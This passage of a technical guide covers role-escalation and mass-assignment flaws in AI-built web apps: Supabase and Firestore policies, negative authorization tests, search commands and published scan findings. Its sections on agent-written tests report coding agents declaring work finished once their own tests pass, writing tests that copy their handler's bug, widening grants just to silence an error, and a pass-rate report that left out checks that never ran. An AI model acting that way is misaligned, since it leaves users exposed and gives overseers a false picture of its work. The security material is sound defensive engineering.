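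A view can undo this protection. PostgreSQL lets callers update simple views, and by default it accesses the underlying table with the privileges of the view's owner. If an agent creates a member directory view as `select * from profiles`, and `authenticated` has permission to update it, Ana can change the role in anyone's row. Creating the view with `security_invoker = true`, available from PostgreSQL 15, applies the caller's privileges and policies instead.

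A guard trigger suits a team that wants to keep `role` where it is and leave the grants alone. In *Help with Implementing Supabase RLS Policy for Specific Field Update*, a forum thread, garyaustin explains that row-level security can't limit fields and suggests a trigger that restores their old values. For `role`, it could look like this:

```sql
create function private.guard_role() returns trigger
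language plpgsql set search_path = ''
as $$
begin
  if current_user in ('anon', 'authenticated') then
    if tg_op = 'INSERT' then
      new.role := 'member';
    else
      new.role := old.role;
    end if;
  end if;
  return new;
end;
$$;

create trigger guard_role
before insert or update on public.profiles
for each row execute function private.guard_role();
```

This function must not be `security definer`. If it were, `current_user` would be the function's owner, so the condition would never hold and the trigger would allow every change. An agent that has just written the sign-up function may well copy `security definer` into this one. The trigger also doesn't protect against an unsafe sign-up function, because that function's insert runs as its owner. The trigger is a deny-list, so each new privileged column needs another line.

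Storing the role in `app_metadata` avoids a table lookup, because the role arrives with the login token:

```sql
using ( ((select auth.jwt()) -> 'app_metadata' ->> 'role') = 'admin' )
```

If the company dismisses an administrator and changes the metadata, the old token still contains `admin` until Supabase refreshes it. The `user_roles` table is better for an application that needs to remove access immediately.

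All of these repairs stop browsers from changing roles, so administrators need a server function to change them. The example below runs on Supabase's servers as an Edge Function. Its secret key gives it access as `service_role`, which bypasses row-level security.

```js
const db = createClient(SUPABASE_URL, SECRET_KEY);

Deno.serve(async (req) => {
  const token = (req.headers.get("Authorization") ?? "").replace("Bearer ", "");
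  const { data: { user } } = await db.auth.getUser(token);
  if (!user) return new Response(null, { status: 401 });

  const { data: caller } = await db.from("user_roles")
    .select("role").eq("user_id", user.id).maybeSingle();
  if (caller?.role !== "admin") return new Response(null, { status: 403 });

  const { user_id, role } = SetRole.parse(await req.json());
  const { error } = await db.from("user_roles").upsert({ user_id, role });
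  return new Response(null, { status: error ? 500 : 204 });
});
```

`SetRole` is a Zod schema with those two fields. The function uses the caller's token only to identify the caller. If it attached the token to its database requests, Supabase would apply the caller's policies despite the secret key, and the update would fail. The function also has the same risks as any other request handler. If a profile function with a secret key passes its whole request body to `update`, Ana can set her own role, and the policies will not prevent it.

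A team that moves all its writes into server functions may not need direct browser access to the database. Harmer and Copplestone's (2026) summary of Supabase's security changes describes an option to disable the Data API when creating a project.

### The equivalent rule in Firestore

Firestore stores documents with fields instead of rows with columns, and a file of security rules decides which requests from browsers succeed. The rule that corresponds to the unsafe policy is short:

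```
match /users/{uid} {
  allow write: if request.auth.uid == uid;
}
```

It lets Ana write any field in her own document, including `role`. The safe version compares the document before and after the write:

```
match /users/{uid} {
  allow read: if request.auth != null && request.auth.uid == uid;

  allow create: if request.auth != null && request.auth.uid == uid
    && request.resource.data.keys().hasOnly(['name', 'avatar_url']);

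  allow update: if request.auth != null && request.auth.uid == uid
    && request.resource.data.diff(resource.data).affectedKeys()
         .hasOnly(['name', 'avatar_url']);
}
```

`resource.data` is the stored document, and `request.resource.data` is the document as it would be after the write. `diff` compares them, and `affectedKeys` returns the fields that the write adds, changes or removes. Unlike `WITH CHECK`, a Firestore rule can therefore check directly that the role has not changed. The update rule needs this comparison because `request.resource.data` includes fields that Ana did not send. If a server had already added `role: "member"`, a rule that checked `keys()` on updates would reject every edit.

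Firestore documents don't need a fixed set of fields. If another rule grants access to anyone whose document contains `isAdmin: true`, Ana can add that field to her document unless a rule like the one above prevents her. A nested map counts as one field in this comparison, so permission to change `settings` covers everything inside it.

Firestore allows a write if any matching rule allows it. Prototypes often contain a general rule such as `match /{document=**} { allow write: if request.auth != null; }`, which lets signed-in users write to any document. Adding a stricter rule below it has no effect until someone deletes the general one.

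Firebase's counterpart to `app_metadata` is the custom claim, which a server sets with the Admin SDK, Firebase's library for trusted code. A security rule can then test `request.auth.token.admin == true`. Changes to custom claims take effect with the same delay as changes to the claims in Supabase's tokens. The Admin SDK bypasses the security rules, so server code that uses it needs its own allow-list.

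### What researchers have tested in agent-built apps

Public findings about these applications mostly concern data that strangers could read. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, describes how Matt Palmer, who works for Lovable's competitor Replit, and his colleague Kody Low scanned applications built with Lovable. Their scan led to the vulnerability record CVE-2025-48757. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* examines a social network for AI agents whose founder said he had written none of its code. Infobae's *Hallan 16 mil bases de datos de Supabase que exponen contraseñas* (2026) reports on a larger scan by UpGuard, which covered Supabase databases in general. The German security firm Crissy Field examined Lovable projects in autumn 2026, and Cybernews reports the results in *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*.

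| Researchers | Sample | Finding | Access tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer and Low, March 2025 | 1,645 applications featured on Lovable's site | 170 exposed information about their users | Reading |
| Wiz, January–February 2026 | Moltbook | About 4.75 million exposed records; Wiz edited a live post | Reading and writing |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 domains with signs of Supabase | 16,326 databases had publicly readable tables | Reading |
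| Crissy Field, autumn 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects on Supabase | 24,664 returned records without a login; email addresses were readable on 7,403 sites | Reading |

These findings don't measure how many applications let users set their own role. Under the unsafe profile policy above, a signed-out visitor gets no rows, so a scan for public data would count Ana's application as protected. Conversely, a table that everyone can read may reject every write, as a list of announcements should. To find the role defect, a researcher has to sign in as an ordinary user and try to change a privileged column, which means altering data in someone else's live application.

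Moltbook is the only case in the table where someone demonstrated a write. Its database lacked row-level security, and Wiz found the publishable key in the page's JavaScript within minutes. After Moltbook's team blocked reads of the sensitive tables, Wiz still changed the title and text of an existing post without logging in. The team's next fix blocked writes.

Wiz reports no attempt to change a role. However, its timeline lists `site_admins` among the tables the team secured in the first fix, and Wiz says the original access allowed reads and writes on all tables. Outsiders could therefore probably have added themselves to `site_admins`, though what the application would then have let them do is unknown. Keeping roles in a separate table offers no protection unless that table has its own grants and policies.

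About 71% of the Supabase projects Crissy Field scanned returned records without a login, but some of those records, such as a restaurant's menu, may have been public by design. The 7,403 sites with readable email addresses, about 21%, better indicate unintended exposure. Palmer and Low found a rate of about 10%, but they sampled applications Lovable had chosen to feature and counted several kinds of user data, so comparing the two scans can't establish whether Lovable's output became less safe.

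UpGuard's figure does not measure AI-written software either. According to Clubic, UpGuard's researchers said that what the exposed sites had in common was that coding agents had created them. But Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026) reports that the researchers cautioned that the investigation does not show that AI helped build all the affected systems. More relevant to this defect, some of the developers had enabled row-level security but written poor policies, so checking only whether the feature was on would not have caught the problem.

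Symbiotic Security, a vendor, claims that 172 of 1,072 sites built with AI tools let anyone modify records without authentication, while only 39 had tables that anyone could fully read. That gap is surprising because, under row-level security, an update also needs a policy that lets the caller read the row. Supabase notes that if a policy's `USING` clause filters out the target row, the update changes zero rows but raises no error. A scanner that counts successful responses would therefore report tables as writable even where nobody can change anything. The 172 figure would be strong evidence only if Symbiotic confirmed that stored values had changed.

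Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable*, an aggregator's summary of one researcher's claims, describes an exam-management app built with Lovable. A faulty authentication function reportedly blocked legitimate users but let strangers alter grades and delete accounts. If the report is accurate, the cause was a reversed permission check, not a role column that users could edit.

### Changed defaults and the companies' replies

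When Palmer reported the problem in March 2025, Lovable told him there was no issue, according to his account in Albergotti's article. Lovable later wrote on X that it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security". In response to Crissy Field, Lovable described a known, industry-wide configuration problem with using Supabase.

Supabase's security chief, Bil Harmer, said the company had not had access to UpGuard's research. He said Supabase projects are secure by default and that the company shares responsibility for security with customers, who control their own configuration. That division is reasonable for database developers but less convincing for someone who typed a description into Lovable. UpGuard attributes many of the faulty configurations to creators who did not know about their database's security settings.

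Supabase has changed its defaults since the Lovable scan. It now enables row-level security for tables that people create in its visual editor. On 25 September 2026, this still did not apply to tables created through the API, which is how coding agents usually work, according to Clubic. Supabase (2026) also announced that browsers would no longer have automatic access to new tables and that a migration would have to grant it explicitly. The company began making this the default for new projects on 30 May and plans to apply it to existing projects on 30 October, although existing tables will keep their grants. Supabase says it is doing this because agents and scripts now create tables without human review.

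Scanners are better at finding unprotected tables than underprotected columns. Supabase's Security Advisor flags tables whose exposure needs review. Supabase's *Changelog* (2026) describes a preview of an RLS Tester that runs `SELECT` queries as any role and shows which policies apply. It can show whether a user can read another user's profile, but a `SELECT` query can't show whether users can change their own role.

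Supabase also publishes an agent skill, a set of instructions for coding tools that includes a step for granting access. The sample migration in its announcement grants `select, insert, update, delete` on the whole table to `authenticated`. If a policy also lets users update their own profile, they can change their own `role`.

The error message for a missing grant creates another risk because it includes the `GRANT` statement that would make the request work. Supabase provides this statement partly so that agents can correct themselves. Suppose a project limits updates to `name` and `avatar_url`, but a page sends back the whole profile, including `role`. PostgreSQL refuses the request with the same error code. If an agent responds by granting `UPDATE` on the whole table, the page works again, but Ana can make herself an administrator. A person should therefore review any migration that grants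 `UPDATE` on `profiles` without listing columns.

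## Writing the tests that functional suites leave out

A coding agent that writes Ana's profile handler may write tests for it too. A typical one logs in as a test user, changes the name and checks the reply:

```js
const res = await api.patch("/api/profile").send({ name: "Ana B" });
expect(res.status).toBe(200);
expect(res.body.name).toBe("Ana B");
```

Other tests might change the email address or confirm that a signed-out visitor gets a 401. All of them pass on both the unsafe handler, which calls `user.update(req.body)`, and a corrected one, which calls `user.update(req.body, { fields: ["name", "email"] })`.

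Let $C$ be the table's columns, $F$ the fields on the form and $K$ the keys in a request. The unsafe handler writes the columns in $K \cap C$ and the corrected handler writes those in $K \cap F$, so a request can reveal the difference only if this set has a member:

$$(K \cap C) \setminus F$$

Functional tests send what the form sends. Every key in $K$ is therefore also in $F$, the set is empty, and more tests of the same kind leave it empty. (SusVibes, a benchmark for coding agents, scores working code and secure code separately.)

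Full line coverage doesn't reveal the vulnerability. The unsafe handler has three statements and no branches, so a test that makes one successful edit executes all of it. The fault is a missing list of permitted columns, and coverage tools only measure whether existing code ran.

Coverage is a weak guide to whether tests will catch bugs in generated code. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 6,066 hard-to-find faults from programs that five language models had written for coding benchmarks. They sampled model-written test suites that maximised statement coverage. These suites triggered 32.9% of the faults, meaning at least one test made the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. They detected only about 1–2%, because the assertions rarely flagged the wrong behaviour. The benchmarks consist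 of programming exercises and the sample contains only the hardest fault for each, so the percentages don't carry over to web handlers, but the distinction between triggering and detecting a fault does. The profile tests above never trigger the fault, while a test that sends `role` and checks only for a 200 response triggers it without detecting it.

### Adding one privileged field to a valid edit

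A negative authorization test attempts a forbidden action and passes only if the action has no effect. For Ana's role, it looks like this:

```js
test("members cannot change their own role", async () => {
  const ana = await User.create({
    name: "Ana", email: "ana@example.com", role: "member", tenant_id: acme.id,
  });
  const api = await logInAs(ana);

  // Control: an ordinary edit works.
  await api.patch("/api/profile").send({ name: "Ana One" });
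  expect((await User.findByPk(ana.id)).name).toBe("Ana One");

  // Attack: the same kind of edit plus one privileged field.
  await api.patch("/api/profile").send({ name: "Ana Two", role: "admin" });
  expect((await User.findByPk(ana.id)).role).toBe("member");
});
```

Without the control, the test could pass even if the handler were vulnerable, because a failed login or a mistyped URL would keep the attack from reaching the handler and leave the role unchanged. The attack includes a valid name change because some handlers reject requests that contain no fields they recognise.

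The forbidden value has to be one that the column would accept. If the application stores roles in capitals, the database may refuse `admin`, and the test will pass on a vulnerable handler. A made-up `tenant_id` causes the same false pass when the column has a foreign key, so the test needs a second, real tenant.

The last line must read the row from the database again, because the `ana` object in the test still holds the values from before the request. `expect(ana.role).toBe("member")` would pass whatever the handler did. Rails programmers call `reload` for this, and Django programmers call `refresh_from_db()`.

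### Why the status code and the response body mislead

A status code describes how the request ended, and either kind of ending is possible with either stored value:

| Response | Stored role | Result | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | `member` | Safe | The handler drops `role` and saves the name |
| 200 | `admin` | Unsafe | The handler saves the whole body |
| 400 | `member` | Safe | A strict schema refuses the request |
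| 500 | `admin` | Unsafe | The handler saves the row, then fails while sending a notification |

A test that requires a 400 or 403 would fail on the first handler, even though that handler is safe, and an agent told to make the test pass might then rewrite working code. Automated API fuzzers face the same difficulty. *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2026) infers access policies from 401 and 403 responses, but a handler that silently drops `role` never sends them.

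The response body can be wrong in both directions. FastAPI's `response_model` may hide a role that the handler has just changed. The opposite can happen in Sequelize:

```js
user.set(req.body);                               // changes the object in memory
await user.save({ fields: ["name", "email"] });   // writes two columns
res.json(user);                                   // the reply contains "admin"
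```

The row still contains `member`, so this handler protects the column even though the reply suggests otherwise.

In a Supabase application, the test has to send the attack with the publishable key and Ana's own login token, then read the row with the secret key. An attack sent with the secret key would succeed even if the policies were correct.

### Every privileged column on every route

One test for `role` leaves `credits`, `org_id` and the other columns unchecked. The matrix of columns and operations supplies the full list. If $C_r$ is the set of columns in the table that route $r$ writes to, and $A_r$ the ones its caller may write, the number of cases is

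$$N = \sum_r |C_r \setminus A_r|.$$

Suppose the application has the ten-column `users` table from the matrix, a `projects` table with six columns and a `tasks` table with seven.

| Route | Columns | Caller may write | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| `POST /api/signup` | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| `PATCH /api/profile` | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| `PATCH /api/admin/users/:id` | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| `POST /api/projects` | 6 | 3 | 3 |
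| `PATCH /api/projects/:id` | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| `POST /api/tasks` | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| `PATCH /api/tasks/:id` | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | | | 37 |

Nobody needs to write 37 tests by hand, because a loop can generate them. This version covers the routes that update a record:

```js
const routes = [
  { name: "self-edit", table: User, writable: ["name", "avatar_url"],
    arrange: memberWithOwnRow,
    send: (api, row, extra) =>
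      api.patch("/api/profile").send({ name: "New name", ...extra }) },
  { name: "administrator edit", table: User,
    writable: ["name", "email", "role", "avatar_url"],
    arrange: adminWithMemberRow,
    send: (api, row, extra) =>
      api.patch(`/api/admin/users/${row.id}`).send({ name: "New name", ...extra }) },
  // one entry for each remaining update route
];

for (const { name, table, writable, arrange, send } of routes) {
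  for (const column of Object.keys(table.getAttributes())) {
    if (writable.includes(column)) continue;

    test(`${name} cannot write ${table.name}.${column}`, async () => {
      const value = forbiddenValue(table, column);  // throws if nobody has chosen one
      const { api, row } = await arrange();
      const before = await table.findByPk(row.id);
      expect(value).not.toEqual(before[column]);
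      await send(api, row, { [column]: value });
      const after = await table.findByPk(row.id);
      expect(after[column]).toEqual(before[column]);
    });
  }
}
```

Each route also needs one control, as in the test for Ana's role. Sending each forbidden field in a separate request keeps one invalid value from hiding a fault in another field. If the database rejects a submitted `org_id`, it also undoes the write to `role` in the same request, so both columns appear safe. At 50 milliseconds each, 37 separate cases take about two seconds.

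The loop reads the column names from the data model, so it also covers columns added later. When someone adds `plan` to `users`, a new test case appears for each `users` route and fails until somebody chooses a forbidden value or marks the column as writable. The `writable` lists must be separate from the application's input schemas. If the test took its list from the `SelfEdit` schema, an agent that added `role` to the schema would also remove the test for `role`.

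The loop tests only the routes in its list, so new routes need a separate check. FastAPI and Rails can both list an application's registered routes, so a short test can compare them with the loop's list and fail if any route that accepts `POST`, `PUT` or `PATCH` is missing. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes what can happen without this kind of check. In a healthcare platform that coding agents had built, one report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had produced a result, so checks that never ran were left out of the total.

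The platform's operator, who had no formal software training, had a good habit of checking tests by recreating the failure they were supposed to catch and confirming that they then failed. Doing this for the profile page means putting `user.update(req.body)` back on a temporary branch and running the suite. The case for `role` should fail, but the case for `id` may still pass because Sequelize ignores a new primary key on a saved record. General mutation testing, in which a tool makes small random changes to the code, is a poor substitute because it is unlikely to add `role` to an allow-list. It can delete `email` from the list, but the functional tests will catch that.

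### Sign-up, nested fields and bulk updates

Sign-up has no earlier row to compare with, so the test compares the new row with the values that the server should have set:

```js
const email = `${crypto.randomUUID()}@example.com`;
await request(app).post("/api/signup").send({
  name: "Ana", email, password: "a long test password", role: "admin",
});
const row = await User.findOne({ where: { email } });
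expect(row?.role ?? "member").toBe("member");
```

The test passes if the server created a member or refused to create anyone. A control test that signs up without `role` must confirm that registration works. Applications often have several ways to create an account, and each needs these tests, including invitation links such as the one through which strangers became administrators in AnythingLLM.

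Any route that creates records also needs a test that submits an `id`, to catch the kind of overwriting that Flowise allowed. The test should create a record in Cobalt, send that record's `id` in a creation request from Acme, and then check that Cobalt's record hasn't changed. Checking only for a new record would miss the overwrite.

The loop also misses nested data. If Ana may write the JSON column `settings`, the loop skips the whole column, including `settings.upload_limit_mb`, so the test needs a separate case for each privileged key in that column. A nested Prisma update can also change the tenant's row while leaving Ana's own row unchanged, so the test has to read the tenant's row.

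If the test database is small, a test can copy every table before and after the request and fail if anything has changed except the permitted columns of the intended row. This check needs exceptions for `updated_at` and log tables, but it catches overwritten records and nested writes without a special case for each.

Bulk routes accept a list of changes:

```json
[
  {"id": "t1", "title": "Draft"},
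  {"id": "t2", "title": "Review", "workspace_id": "cobalt"}
]
```

The test should put the privileged field in the last item of a bulk request, because a handler may validate only the first. Another case should include the `id` of a Cobalt task among those of Acme's tasks. A bulk route may save some items and refuse others, so the test must read every row named in the request. A route that is safe for single records can also be unsafe in bulk. For example, Sequelize's bulk operations skip per-record hooks unless the programmer sets `individualHooks: true`, so a hook that restores the old role may never run.

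### Whether models write these tests unprompted

The best available figures count tests of any kind, so they give only an upper limit for authorization tests. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,387 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in which coding agents had altered Java or Python program code. Only 49.6% included any change to a test, so about half could not have included a new authorization test.

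The tests that agents did add often missed the new code. Among merged pull requests with test changes, the agent's tests increased coverage of its own changed lines in 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python cases. Error handling had the worst coverage. Tests never ran 81.0% of the new lines in Python's exception-handling blocks or 86.0% of those in Java's try-catch blocks, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. Code that rejects a request containing `role` is similar to error handling because it runs only when something goes wrong.

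*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 42.9% of agent-supported pull requests include tests, compared with 40.0% of human-authored ones. But a developer who doesn't test for role changes may still know that members shouldn't be able to make themselves administrators. An agent told only to "let users edit their profile" would have to infer both that rule and the need to test it, so it will probably omit this test more often than it omits tests in general.

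Models do much better at writing security tests when asked for them. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) presents a pipeline in which models write security tests for web backends. The pipeline discards only 1.4 tests per scenario on average. *Towards Leveraging LLMs to Generate Abstract Penetration Test Cases from Software Architecture* (2026) prompted models for tests of five authorization and access-control weaknesses. In the best cases, 93% of the results were useful and 86% were correct, but they were descriptions of attacks, not runnable programs.

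Negative test cases may be harder for models than positive ones. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) compared GPT-5's test cases with the right answers and found that 13 of the 14 wrong ones were negative. All 13 came from three ambiguously worded requirements. Nine came from "A professor cannot teach colleagues", because the model took "colleagues" to mean any other professor. A rule such as "members cannot change billing details" could be misread in a similar way, and a matrix that names the columns avoids this.

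### Reparo's allow-and-deny cases

*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on model-written authorization tests. It covers 228 GitHub repositories that use Cedar, OpenFGA or Rego, three languages for writing access rules separately from the rest of an application. The Reparo system collects relevant code, comments and documentation from a repository and gives them to one model, which writes an access policy. A model from a different family uses the same material to write test cases, each consisting of a request and the expected decision (allow or deny). Where the evidence supports both decisions, the second model writes a pair of cases that differ in a single condition, like the control and the attack in Ana's test.

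Two reviewers checked a random sample of 390 cases, 130 per language. They counted a case as correct only if it was supported by the evidence, tested the intended behaviour, and was complete and well formed. The ranges below cover the different pairs of models.

| Language | Correct on review | Ran successfully | Share of policy exercised | Share exercised by both test writers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
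| Cedar | 93.1% | 86.4–87.9% | 56.3–70.2% | 70.6–75.3% |
| OpenFGA | 96.9% | 93.7–99.2% | 51.3–78.1% | 75.0–82.7% |
| Rego | 91.5% | 86.7–92.7% | 60.0–68.1% | 76.5–82.1% |

The share of the policy tested is measured in rules for Cedar, relations for OpenFGA and lines for Rego. Between 44% and 59% of the cases expected a denial, so a model with clear instructions also tests requests that should be refused. Missing tests are a bigger problem than wrong ones. A team could accept a few wrong cases per hundred, because each one fails visibly and someone can correct it. But a single model left between a fifth and a half of the policy untested, and no failing test reveals that gap.

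These results transfer only partly to request handlers. In Reparo, a request consists of a user, an action, a resource and some context. Ana's ordinary edit and her attack have the same user (Ana), action (update) and resource (her profile), so both would get the answer "allow" unless the context included the submitted field names. A model could therefore write correct cases in this format without ever testing for mass assignment, which requires each case to name a column.

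On 12 Cedar repositories, the policies matched the test cases 91.9% of the time when the policy-writing model had code, comments and documentation, but only 63.8% when it had code alone. The model's prompt also instructs it to follow the code when sources conflict. This is the wrong rule for a vulnerable handler, because `user.update(req.body)` suggests that users are allowed to change every field.

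### When one model writes the handler and its tests

Mostofa and colleagues used different models for policies and tests, but warn that the models may make the same mistakes because they are given the same evidence. An ordinary coding session has less separation, since one model writes the handler and then its tests in a single conversation.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect using benchmark programming tasks. They had five models write tests for faulty programs, either with the whole conversation in which the model had apparently written the program, or in a fresh session with only the task description. Tests from the continuing conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests from the fresh session. The gap appeared in all five models, and line coverage was mostly above 95% either way.

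Asking for more careful reasoning didn't remove the effect. In a related comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 was prompted to question and revise its own tests. It produced nearly twice as many tests as the fresh session given only the description, but they found fewer faults. Once a model had seen the program, adding the task description improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average, which suggests that the model was mostly testing what the code already did. A model that had seen the profile handler might write a test called "updates all submitted fields" that sends `role: "admin"` and expects `admin` back. That test would pass now and fail once someone repaired the handler.

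A fresh session solves only part of the problem. Konstantinou and colleagues also tried deliberately vague task descriptions, and the resulting tests were still better than tests written with the code in view. But even a vague description of a programming exercise covers the behaviour under test, while "let users edit their profile" doesn't mention roles. A model that reads only this sentence can't copy the handler's mistake, but nothing in the sentence prompts it to send `role` either. It also needs the matrix, or at least the list of columns and an instruction to test each one missing from the form.

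Model-written tests can also be too strict. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that suites from models with 3 to 72 billion parameters caught 94–99.8% of wrong programs but accepted only 19–42% of correct ones, mainly because the tests contained invented requirements and wrong expected outputs. These models are small by current standards, but a test that requires a 403 for Ana's extra field has the same kind of error. Checking the stored row instead avoids it.

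A second agent can't reliably replace the missing test. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) asked ten current models to judge finished code, and they were right 53% of the time. Agents in the same study declared their work complete once their own tests passed, although those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. The tasks were general Python changes, not security work. A check from outside helped. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong. The loop's test names, such as "self-edit cannot write User.role", already give an agent the route and column it needs for the repair.

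## Finding and repairing the defect in existing generated code

A team that takes over a generated application usually has no matrix of writable columns and no tests built from one. The application may also have hundreds of routes. It is quicker to start from the database writes, because only some of them take their column names from the request:

1. Search the source for writes whose column names come from the request.
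2. List the privileged columns in every table.
3. Trace which routes lead from such a write to a privileged column.
4. Confirm each suspect by sending a request in a test environment.
5. Repair the handler and any others that share its mistake.
6. Send the same request again, along with an ordinary edit.

### From a text search to a confirmed flaw

Plain text search is good enough for the first step. These commands use ripgrep, a search tool for source code:

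```sh
# Express: the body appears inside a call that writes
rg -nUi '(create|update|upsert|insert|assign)\w*\([^;]*\breq\.body\b' src

# JavaScript and TypeScript: code that copies a whole object
rg -n 'Object\.assign\(|\.\.\.(req\.)?(body|data|input)\b' src

# Rails
rg -n 'permit!|to_unsafe_h|permit_all_parameters' app config

# Laravel
rg -n 'request->all\(\)|guarded = \[\]|Unguarded|forceFill' app

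# Python
rg -n 'fields\s*=\s*.__all__|setattr\(|\*\*(request|data|payload)' .

# Java, C# and Go: check the type that each match fills in
rg -n '@RequestBody|\[Http(Post|Put|Patch)|ShouldBind' .
```

The first command also matches safe code such as `create({ name: req.body.name })`, so someone has to read the results. The second is needed because handlers often pass the body to another function, where it has a different name. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Flowise package* describes a Flowise endpoint that forwarded the whole request body to its service layer. Users could overwrite `credential`, the column that holds their password hash, without giving their current password. A search for `req.body` beside a database call can miss a write like that.

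One match is a reason to look for more of the same. GitLab lists at least eleven mass assignment advisories for Flowise in 2026, covering ten kinds of record, including users, tools, variables and evaluations. Many have the same cause as the custom-template flaw. OSV's *GHSA-mq4r-h2gh-qv7x* adds an endpoint for sales leads that copied the whole body even for visitors who had not logged in. (None of these advisories attributes the code to a language model.)

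For the second step, PostgreSQL can print every table with its columns:

```sql
SELECT table_name, string_agg(column_name, ', ' ORDER BY ordinal_position)
FROM information_schema.columns
WHERE table_schema = 'public'
GROUP BY table_name;
```

Names alone will not identify all the privileged columns. `credential` is an obvious candidate, but Flowise also had `deployed` and `isPublic`, which control whether a workflow is live and who can see it. Searching for places where the program reads each column helps find the others. A column that appears in an `if` statement, an access policy or a billing calculation is probably privileged.

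The third step is to join the two lists. A request body may contain nested objects, so a route can set a privileged column in a table it doesn't appear to write to. GitLab's *GHSA-48m6-ch88-55mj* (2026) reports that Flowise Cloud's registration endpoint accepted nested objects that let a stranger influence which organisation the new account belonged to and which roles it had. Routes that need no login should come first in the queue, followed by those open to any ordinary user.

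A suspect handler may still be safe, because shared code sometimes strips fields before the handler runs. The fourth step is to run a negative authorization test to determine whether the handler is vulnerable.

### What static analysis can trace

Static analysers read source code without running it. To find injection flaws, they follow data from a source, such as a request, to a sink, such as a database query, and raise an alert if nothing on the way makes the data safe. They have little to follow when the flaw is a missing ownership check. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a handler that fetches an invoice by the number in the address. The request legitimately determines which invoice the handler looks up, and the fault is that no condition requires the invoice to belong to the caller's account. That condition isn't always needed, because some applications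 let everyone read every invoice.

In mass assignment, data flows from the request body to the write, but this flow differs from the one in an injection. Both `user.update({ name: req.body.name })` and `user.update(req.body)` pass Ana's data to the same call, but only the second lets her choose the keys. A useful rule therefore has to stop following the data once the program picks out a named property, or it will report every form in the application.

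Semgrep, a scanner that matches patterns in code, can express a simple version:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: whole-body-write
    languages: [javascript, typescript]
    severity: ERROR
    message: The request body supplies the column names for this write.
    patterns:
      - pattern-either:
          - pattern: $X.create($REQ.body, ...)
          - pattern: $X.update($REQ.body, ...)
          - pattern: $X.findByIdAndUpdate($ID, $REQ.body, ...)
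          - pattern: Object.assign($X, $REQ.body)
      - pattern-not: $X.$METHOD($REQ.body, {..., fields: [...], ...})
```

The last line exempts calls that use Sequelize's `fields` option. This rule catches the original profile handler, but it would miss Flowise's `Object.assign(newTemplate, body)`, where `body` is a parameter of a service function. Catching that call requires an analysis that follows values between functions.

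Some static analysers have ready-made rules for mass assignment in particular frameworks. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, has a Ruby query, `rb/insecure-mass-assignment`, which tracks request parameters into Rails model calls. It also files its JavaScript queries for prototype pollution under CWE-915, so a JavaScript query with that label doesn't necessarily look for writable database columns. Semgrep's public rules include ones for Django calls that unpack a request into `objects.create`, for Laravel models with an empty `$guarded`, and for overposting in ASP.NET. Rule sets change often, and a rule for one ORM may not cover another. The surest way to check whether a scanner detects the defect in a project is to add a known vulnerable handler on a temporary branch and run the scanner there. If it misses that handler, a lack of alerts in the rest of the project is no evidence of safety.

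Even with a perfect trace, a scanner can't determine which columns users are allowed to set. It would report `Feedback.create(req.body)` on a table that holds only a message and a rating. It would accept `user.update(SelfEdit.parse(req.body))` even if somebody had added `role` to `SelfEdit`, because the request passes through a schema before the write. FLINT, which traces the origin of each written identifier, narrows this gap for owner references, but a general rule can't identify a column such as `credits` or `plan` as privileged. A team can find such columns by searching its input schemas for the names on its own privileged list, which requires no data-flow analysis.

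### ABSENTIA and its thirty advisories

A language model can also infer the policy from the code. ABSENTIA first maps the application. Its agents work out how the project declares routes, reads request values and queries the database, then write search patterns for each. An ordinary program applies the patterns and builds a graph that links every route to the code behind it.

A separate agent then examines each route. It lists the properties that the route should guarantee, finds the code that enforces each one, and tries to describe a request that violates the property but that the route would still accept. For Ana's profile page, one property would be that members cannot change their own role, and her request with `"role": "admin"` would violate it. The agent must report the property, the relevant lines, the request and its effect, so that it is hard to report a vague suspicion.

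Duarte and colleagues tested this on 30 published advisories from 25 open-source applications, each with the vulnerable code and the official fix. ABSENTIA and both agent baselines used the same open-weight model, MiniMax-2.5.

| Method | Advisories found | Average reports per advisory | Reports confirmed by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 of 30 | Not given | Not given |
| Semgrep | 0 of 30 | 213 | Not given |
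| Agent told to audit the repository | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
| Agents assigned one route each | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
| ABSENTIA | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

Almost all of the improvement came from assigning one route to each agent. The agent with the whole repository was allowed 200 turns but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it treated the task as finished. A reviewer who uses a coding agent should therefore give it a list of routes and ask for a separate verdict on each. The framework's route listing is a better starting point than the agent's search, since three of ABSENTIA's misses were routes that never entered its graph, and replacing MiniMax-2.5 with Claude Sonnet 5 recovered none of them.

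The 51% precision is probably too high. In a blind check of a sample of ABSENTIA's authorization findings, a security researcher confirmed 42%, while the model that produced the 51% figure confirmed 50% of the same findings. ABSENTIA also reported two of its 19 correct findings again on the fixed code, so the stricter score counts only 17. A run cost between $2 and $316, with a median of $44.

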